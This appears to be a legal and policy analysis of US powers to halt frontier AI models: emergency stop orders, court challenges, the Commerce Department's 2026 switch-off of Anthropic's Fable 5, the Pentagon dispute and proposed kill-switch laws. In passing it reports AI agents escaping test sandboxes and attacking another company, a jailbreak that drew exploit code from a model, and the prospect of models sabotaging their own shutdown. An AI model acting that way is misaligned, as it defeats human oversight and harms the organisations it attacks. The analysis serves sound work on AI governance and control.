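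The second order would probably fail. Experts could reasonably disagree with the forecast, so a hearing would be valuable, and the developer might wait months for one. Stopping a tenth of the same research for six months would cost about $960m. If the forecast has a 50% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $480m, and the official would need to show a 48% chance of a $1bn disaster during the time it would take to hold a hearing first.

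However, if the possible harm were a $1 trillion catastrophe, a chance of about one in 2,000 would justify the same order. By this arithmetic, an official could justify stopping almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Courts avoid this problem, at least in these cases, by asking for some assurance that the order has a factual basis and that the government can't wait. This will frustrate people who worry mainly about unlikely catastrophes, but they can often get what they want with a fast hearing. If the dangerous model will take three months to train, the supervisor has time to hold a hearing in the first two weeks.

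The second order could be lawful even though it relies on a forecast. The mining law allowed officials to act on what they could "reasonably" expect to happen soon. A court would probably uphold the order if outside testers had seen an early version of the model escape from two sandboxes, and if the order lasted ten days with a hearing in the first week. The 72-hour order could become unlawful if the supervisor renewed it twenty times without a hearing, since that would in effect put the developer under a two-month stop.

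The quality of the evidence and the date of the hearing seem to matter more than how much the firm loses. Long Beach lost its case even though it had been deprived of control of its whole business.

The order that is easiest to defend in court may be too short to help. A 72-hour stop issued on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI found that agents controlled Artifactory, would have expired on 8 July, the day agents began to get out again. To keep the stop in force, the supervisor would have needed to hold its hearing and win an extension within those three days.

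### Whether a stop order restricts speech

A developer might also argue that its model is protected speech. Courts have accepted a version of this argument for ordinary software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online because of what the program did. The law on AI models is less settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

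The supervisor has a good reply if it is stopping agents from breaking into computers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. Selling books is protected, but the state was acting against the prostitution. Likewise, an escaped agent's attack is not protected just because the model behind it can also write essays.

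This reply would be much weaker if officials barred a developer from publishing model weights or research, because then they would be stopping publication itself. Courts are most suspicious of restraints imposed before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to a judge promptly and prove their case. An AI supervisor that wanted to block publication should expect to do the same.

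An intervention can also be unlawful because of officials' motives. Lin found that the measures against Anthropic were retaliation for its public criticism of the government, so they violated the First Amendment whether or not a model counts as speech. She relied heavily on officials' public statements, including the president's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company". A supervisor with sound technical grounds could therefore lose its case because a politician boasted about punishing the firm.

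### Compensation for the developer

A developer might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The claim would rarely prevent an order, because the usual remedy is payment afterwards. But the compensation for a frontier model could be large enough to make officials hesitate.

The mine owners also raised this objection. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it because they had not identified any particular property that the law had taken. The Court said that the relevant factors in a case about particular property would include the economic impact on the owner, interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

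A 72-hour stop would almost certainly not count as a taking. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. A permanent ban on using a model that cost billions to train would be harder to defend. However, in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court said that owners of commercial goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. The government also owes nothing for banning a use that nuisance law already forbade.

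The form of the order also affects whether the government must pay compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court treated a demand that farmers hand over part of their raisin crop as a taking. The government would probably have to pay if it ordered a developer to hand over its weights so that officials could use the model, but it might not if it ordered the developer to keep the model switched off.

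### Who may decide the case after Jarkesy

Due process concerns when a firm gets its hearing, while a separate line of cases concerns who may hold it. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not use in-house judges to fine people for securities fraud. The Court reasoned that fines are a traditional court remedy and that juries heard fraud cases long before the SEC existed. But it kept an exception for cases involving "public rights", which Congress may let an agency decide. It also left in place *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that allowed an agency to fine employers under detailed new workplace safety rules.

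Bank supervisors have so far done well in court under *Jarkesy*. In September 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the OCC's industry bans and $250,000 in penalties against two former executives of a failed Texas bank, according to Orrick's *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action* (2025). The OCC dropped its case against Claudia Russ Anderson, the Wells Fargo risk officer, a month later, so fear of losing under *Jarkesy* explains that decision only in part, if at all.

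In August 2026 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the FDIC's ban on Frank Bonan, a bank chairman who had pushed through an unsound loan, and a $105,000 penalty against him. The judges said that whether Bonan was entitled to a jury was a "close and challenging call", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds FDIC’s in-house enforcement process* (2026). They also rejected his complaint that the FDIC had acted as both prosecutor and judge.

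The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) compares the two courts' different reasons. The Fifth Circuit relied on the long history of Congress and the executive controlling national and insured banks, an argument an AI supervisor could not use because AI has no such history. In Bonan's case, the judges asked whether courts at the country's founding heard similar claims, and found that they did not. That reasoning helps an AI supervisor more, provided its rules are new and specific. For instance, a third appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration impose its own fines over the packing of hazardous goods such as flammable paint. A rule on how to seal off a test environment would be much like that, but a general rule against creating unreasonable danger would resemble negligence, which juries have decided for centuries.

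A decision in March 2026 is more worrying for anyone who wants an agency to issue stop orders. The FTC had barred Intuit, which sells tax software, for 20 years from advertising its products as free unless they met certain conditions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit threw out this cease-and-desist order, even though the order imposed no fine. The court thought that deceptive advertising claims resembled old fraud claims and therefore belonged before a federal judge. The Constitutional Accountability Center had argued that the lawmakers who created the FTC saw such orders differently because the orders govern only future conduct. The government did not appeal. The FTC Act lets a company challenge an order wherever it does business, so Intuit, based in California, could choose the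 Fifth Circuit. An AI law with the same rule would give developers the same choice of courts.

*Axon v. FTC* (2023) lets firms challenge an agency even earlier. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, argued that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court allowed it to bring that claim in a district court without waiting for the agency to finish its case. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Burgess v. Whang* records an August 2025 ruling against a banker, which held that district courts cannot block FDIC enforcement proceedings. The judges relied on a federal law that expressly forbids such interference, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Wins Appeal Over Enforcement Action Against Bank Executive*.

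Congress could put a similar bar in an AI law. But the Supreme Court approved the mine closures partly because operators could go to court, so Congress should leave emergency orders open to quick review. It could also let the developer move its case to a federal court, an option the Congressional Research Service discusses, or let the supervisor sue there from the start. Bank supervisors generally can't bring these cases in federal court, so they would have nowhere to bring them if they lost their in-house procedure.

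The government can still act in the first few days. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. The judge would also provide the independent check on the supervisor. But a judge may need hours or days to understand the evidence, so a sensible law could let the supervisor stop the agents for 72 hours on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

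### Emergency power without a statute

Congress had granted all of the immediate powers that the Supreme Court upheld in the cases on mines and banks. An executive who claims emergency power without a statute is in a much weaker position, as President Harry Truman found in 1952. Hours before a steel strike that he said would endanger soldiers in Korea, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither provided it.

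Jackson, who had approved the Long Beach seizure five years earlier, agreed with the result and wrote the opinion that courts now rely on most. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. Truman's action was in the last category, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize businesses in labour disputes. It had instead let presidents ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days, which Truman had not done.

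If a president ordered a developer to stop training and no statute authorized the order, it would start in Jackson's uncertain middle category. If Congress then passed an AI safety law that deliberately left out a shutdown power, a later president's order would fall in the weakest category. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a stronger legal basis because export law already provided for such letters. But officials have to stay within the statute they cite. Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth cited.

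An unlawful order can stay in effect for weeks before the Supreme Court rules on it. Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Court did not rule against him until 2 June. The steel companies obeyed under protest while they sued. An AI developer might do the same, but if it refused, no statute would let officials fine it or require its cloud provider to cut off its computing power.

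## Powers already used against solvent AI developers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its two most capable AI models, three days after their release. Anthropic did not need the government's money. The department relied on export law, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Other officials have acted against solvent developers through military purchasing rules, consumer law and driving permits.

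### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use. It passed riskier requests about computer security, biology or chemistry to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

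Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, meaning a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

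On 26 June Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed unavailable while Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

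### How serious the bypass was

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest case for the order, made by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

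Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

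Anthropic's tests are fairly good evidence that attackers did not need Fable 5 to do what Amazon had done. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have done next with the same technique, and Anthropic ran them itself with a great deal of money at stake. The government left other models with the same demonstrated abilities on the market. Anthropic also reports that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide switch-off.

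### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires one named company to get a licence for a stated item. The department does not publish these letters, and they take effect without the public consultation that a general rule would require. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

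Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

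Neither fits the order well. The regulation covers military intelligence in a list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national. Also, a customer abroad who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

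The government could reply that letting people use a model can give away its abilities. In a practice called distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with ordinary software that weakens the government's reply. Export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the finished version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

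Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a hacking tool. That argument is more plausible, but it would support a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on the whole model. He considers the legal basis plausible overall, and stronger than the basis for the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic.

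Anthropic still had strong reasons to obey first and argue later. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald, and a wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The threat of prison deters executives in a way that a fine on a rich company does not. The 18-day switch-off was also expensive. Anthropic's total sales over 18 days were worth about $3.3bn at its third-quarter rate, so it lost around $330m if the two models would have earned a tenth of that.

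A court challenge would have been difficult. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that firms normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. A firm can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under the export law or violated the Constitution, but it ordinarily can't ask a judge to decide whether the evidence was good enough, which was the main point in dispute.

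A customer then sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute and interfered with the company's contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. An agency can therefore use this power for a few weeks with hardly any risk that a judge will rule on it.

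### Scoring the letter

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1987 order to shut the Peach Bottom plant is a useful standard for comparison because officials also acted immediately against a solvent company.

| | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Peach Bottom order, 1987 | Score for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak, under a rule about foreign military intelligence | Operators asleep on duty | Poor |
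| Evidence | No specifics in the letter, some given verbally | Findings stated in the order | Poor |
| Speed | Models off within hours | 36 hours to shut down | Excellent |
| Scope | Every foreign national, so in practice every user | The reactors at one plant | Poor |
| Exit | Negotiated in 18 days, with no published criteria | Approved plan and a vote by commissioners after 25 months | Mixed |

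The poor scores arose because Lutnick did not have to set out his evidence or get agreement from anyone outside the Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that officials had held no interagency review before sending the letter and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but he did not publish one.

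Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had already written to Lutnick about the order. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export statute requires when officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler's answer covers at most the interagency part of that process.

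The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that such an important decision seemed disconnected from any reasoned and transparent process. It found it troubling in itself that so few facts were known, and wanted Congress to pass a law. The objection is strong because it doesn't depend on Anthropic being right about the jailbreak. Even if officials had judged the danger correctly, nobody outside the government could tell, and a later official could use the same power against a developer for much worse reasons.

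The arguments for the secret order justify a short one better than one with no end date. Publishing the details of a working jailbreak would have helped attackers, and no other American power could have taken a released model offline within hours. The negotiations also produced a fix that Anthropic might otherwise have thought unnecessary. But officials could have shown the evidence to a judge in private within a few days.

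On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Days earlier, before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a similar power, to be used after outside testers found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

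When the licence requirement was withdrawn, Lutnick recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with officials on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

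Kessler extended the threat to other developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and created a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if a developer did not volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had a fuller framework by October but had not published it. Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system.

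The power also has a large gap, because the Commerce Department can act only when technology reaches a foreigner. An is-informed letter could have stopped OpenAI's foreign employees from using the prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but American staff could have continued the same tests. A safety regulator would want nearly the opposite, since some of those foreign employees might have been best able to repair the sandbox.

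### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Department of War's campaign against Anthropic in early 2026 shows that officials can also pressure a solvent developer for being too restrictive. The facts are in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200m. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

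Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5pm on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors. He also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry to meet defence needs, as a way to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin noticed that the two threats were contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

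The $200m contract gave officials little leverage, because it was worth about one day's sales at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The ban on defence contractors was much more serious, because many large companies sell something to the military and the ban initially covered even their work unrelated to defence.

Two courts then reached different results, partly because the department had used two statutes. Lin ruled for Anthropic under a law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly negotiated over a contract.

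On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by a 2–1 vote. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked.

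Henderson's reading fits the wording better, because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which both describe hostile acts.

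## Proposed powers to shut down AI models, and what a shutdown involves

In 2026 federal officials acted against Anthropic under laws that Congress had written for exports and military purchasing. Several proposals would instead give officials a power designed for stopping a dangerous AI model. The proposals differ in how serious the situation must be before officials can act, and most don't specify what a developer has to switch off, which is harder to settle than the term "kill switch" suggests.

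### The proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch and undergo outside audits, and would have made their liability for harm clearer. Several of those developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires disclosure. On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave state agencies two months to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch that an outside organisation would keep testing. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of mind to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November.

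Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The oldest proposal is California ballot initiative 2025-034. Six months before the attack on Hugging Face, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) proposed a state commission that could issue emergency orders. In the latest formal step, the Attorney General of California issued *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the official title and summary that a sponsor needs before collecting signatures.

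UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the conditions for a shutdown order in California's report. CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system.

| | California's report | AI Kill Switch Act | Initiative 2025-034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A new commission of seven |
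| Trigger | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing human control, where the developer does not act | A "covered incident" that has already happened outside testing | An evident and immediate risk of catastrophe, people about to lose control of a model, or active evasion of safety controls that the law requires |
| Standard of evidence | "Compelling" | None stated | "Substantial" |
| Binds at once? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
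| Court review | Developer can ask for a temporary injunction | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days | First hearing within 72 hours of filing, on request |
| How it ends | Officials withdraw it when the danger has passed | No rule | After 14 days, unless a hearing leads to an extension of up to 60 days |
| Status | Recommendation that needs legislation | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Title and summary issued in February 2026 |

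Another federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in the U.S. House, would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, it combines audits, incident reports and an emergency authority with a bar on state law in three specific areas. If it passed, California might lose some of the powers its governor wants, depending on what those areas cover.

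### California's order and its conditions

Under the California plan described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a developer must contain a fault as soon as it discovers one. Officials step in only if the danger is grave, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack, and the developer can't or won't deal with it. They must then use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. If one test leaked, for example, they would stop that test and leave ChatGPT running.

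This makes sense as long as the developer understands its system better than anyone in government, as it nearly always will. But it works only if officials hear about the problem. California now gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report proposes 48 hours, or 24 when a catastrophe is imminent. Counting from the alert of 27 June 2026, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face, and a 48-hour deadline on 29 June, nine days before the agents got out again.

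Even then, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to recognise the alert as reportable, and they had just advised that the run could continue. SB 53's present definition would not have helped them, because it covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The report would widen that definition.

Officials might also have struggled to produce "compelling" evidence, which is a demanding standard for an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs only adequate evidence to defend an immediate order. A single alert that the firm's own staff thought harmless might have met the NRC's standard, but it was hardly compelling. The initiative's standard of "substantial evidence" is less demanding than it sounds, because American courts generally use the phrase to mean evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough.

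The rule for ending an order in California's plan looks too generous to developers. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding that agents controlled its Artifactory service. It had blocked only the flaws it knew of. Officials with the same information might well have agreed that the danger had passed and withdrawn an order. When the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987, the owner could restart it only after showing that it had found and fixed the cause. A similar condition would make California's plan much stronger.

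After each order, California's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, draw lessons and update its safety guidance. Federal law requires a similar review after an expensive bank failure, but the supervising agency's inspector general conducts it, and that job includes asking whether the supervisor acted too late. An emergency office that had taken part in the response would find it awkward to criticise the officials it had worked with.

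### The cap on self-improving AI

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input and the successor can then do the same. The worry is that people will lose track of how the technology is changing and eventually lose control of it. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research, and officials could restrict that research if it posed a catastrophic risk.

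The closest precedent is the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets, which also limited growth without closing the business. But banks have common accounting rules for assets, and no such rules exist for automated AI research. An agent that fixes a bug in the software for preparing training data is helping to build the next model, and so is an agent that orders parts for the data centre, though less directly. A definition that covers only work done without human input would also be easy to get around, since a developer could pay someone to approve each design without reading it.

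The type of limit also matters. If a developer spends 10% of its computing power on automated research and the state caps the share at that level, the developer can still double its automated research by doubling its total computing power. A limit on the amount of computing power used for automated research would prevent this, although better models would still produce more research per hour of computing.

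A regulator could instead base the limit on how much people can check. It might require a human reviewer to approve every change that a model proposes to its successor's training or safety tests. If the models proposed 400 changes a day and each took an hour to review, the developer would need 50 reviewers working eight-hour days. With 20 reviewers, it could accept only 160 changes a day. The developer would object to the delay, but the cap is meant to slow it down.

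There are reasonable objections to any such cap. CalMatters reports only that some experts believe the practice is dangerous, and automated research can find security flaws that human staff would miss. A cap could exempt security repairs, but developers would then have a reason to describe much of their other work as repairs.

The initiative treats any step that enables recursive self-improvement as a "capability expansion", meaning a change that materially increases the risk of harm. Companies certified by the commission would have to give 14 days' notice of an ordinary expansion, and other companies 45 days. The commission could require companies to get its approval for high-risk expansions. The AI Kill Switch Act has no provision on self-improvement.

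### Gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could act only after an incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* therefore treats the attack as a warning rather than an incident that would have triggered the law. The government could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents left that environment when they ran code on another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer's lawyers would rely on those words.

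The definition of a covered company creates another gap. The company must offer the technology to outsiders and must have earned at least $500m from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" here means one particular model, the bill excludes unreleased prototypes, like the one mainly responsible for the July attack, and models in their first months on sale. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this, since the bill requires an updated definition within 90 days and every year after that. But the bill's list of actions covers only models in use and does not mention training runs.

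Where the bill does apply, the trigger is very broad. A loss of control includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This might include an agent that was asked to find a customer a cheap flight and also enrolled him in the airline's loyalty scheme. The order has to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary couldn't lawfully close ChatGPT over something that minor. But because the definition excludes testing, if a test showed that a model would probably sabotage its own shutdown, the Secretary would have to wait until it did so in real use.

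The bill gives the developer very little procedural protection. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The bill provides for a hearing only before a fine. The developer's first neutral decision-maker would be an appeals court, which normally works from written records and does not hear witnesses. Judges weighing the developer's interest against the need for speed would probably prefer the initiative, under which an order lapses after 14 days if no hearing has been held.

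The penalties are also weaker than they look. A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20m a day. OpenAI expects revenue of about $96m a day in 2026, so it could defy an order to shut everything down, pay the maximum fine and keep nearly four-fifths of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would matter much more than the fine. Another clause excuses a technical defect that the developer corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a kill switch that failed in an emergency, as long as the developer fixed it within that time.

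The text of the AI Kill Switch Act that Lieu published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The sponsors therefore seem to have drafted the bill's exception for testing before they knew how dangerous a test could be. The date also counts against the concerns, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

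### Delaying one developer at a time

The initiative would also let the commission delay a company's next capability expansion by up to 180 days if the company's safety plan was materially inadequate and a certified competitor had shown that better practices were feasible. The company could end the delay early by fixing the deficiency. This slower power has no close equivalent in banking or nuclear law.

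The idea is to stop careless firms from overtaking careful ones. A developer that spent money on a better sandbox could gain a competitive advantage, because the commission might hold back rivals that hadn't. This addresses the common complaint that safety rules put the firms that follow them at a disadvantage.

But the commission could never delay the whole industry, because it could delay a company for a failing in some area only if another company had shown better practices there. OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that every major laboratory had found the same problem with its agents. If that is true, the commission could not have issued a delay order over the problem, however serious it was, and would have had to use its emergency power instead. Under banking law, supervisors can find a practice imprudent even if it is widespread.

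### What the proposals borrow and what they leave out

The emergency orders most resemble the NRC's, because they take effect immediately and are contested afterward. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure resembles the mining law that let inspectors close part of a mine. The state's cap on self-improvement and the initiative's delay orders resemble the growth restrictions in bank cease-and-desist orders. Regular outside testing follows the long-standing practice of bank examinations and nuclear inspections.

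None of these three proposals requires officials to issue an order, whereas prompt corrective action makes restrictions on a weakly capitalised bank compulsory. The bill and the initiative provide only that officials "may" issue an order. An official worried about the economic effects, as NRC staff apparently were at Davis-Besse, could wait.

The proposals also lack a power to remove executives. The initiative comes closest. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), executives could owe up to $1m for each knowing violation, and specified wilful conduct could bring two to six years in prison. But these penalties punish past conduct, and a prosecutor would need a long time to obtain them, so they would not quickly remove a reckless head of research.

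A developer would not need a general operating licence. The commission's approval of high-risk expansions would work like one, but the company could go ahead with an ordinary expansion if the commission missed its deadline. If the commission were understaffed, many expansions would go ahead because no one had read the notice in time. By contrast, a reactor that the NRC has shut stays shut until the NRC agrees to a restart.

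### Stopping a model, step by step

If officials order a developer to shut down a model, no single switch will stop customers and the developer's own staff from using it and also stop the developer from training a successor. Al Bayan lists stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access among the procedures that California wants developers to prepare with their cloud providers.

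A training run, in which thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the successor's weights, is the easiest part to stop. Engineers can end the job with a command, and a cloud company that owns the chips can cut off the developer's access. Developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, during training, so a sudden stop wastes only the work done since the last checkpoint. If 50,000 chips cost $3 an hour each and the last checkpoint is 20 minutes old, the stop wastes $50,000 of computing.

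An inspector could check whether a training run has stopped by looking for a drop in the data centre's electricity use. But electricity use would hardly fall if the developer gave the chips another job, so the inspector would also need the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips. The inspector would need some control over the run's checkpoints too, because the developer could use them to restart it in another building. Stopping a run takes nothing away from customers immediately, but they wait longer for a better model.

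Internal use is much harder to verify. Staff and automated systems at a developer may use a model for months before its release. Usually only the developer can stop this, by taking the model off its internal servers and cancelling the keys that other programs use to reach it. An inspector would have to read the server logs and would still depend on the developer for a complete list of servers. Tips are therefore valuable, as they were at Peach Bottom, and California's report proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Stopping internal use would also make work harder for the developer's engineers, who might have to repair a leaking sandbox without the model they normally use to write code.

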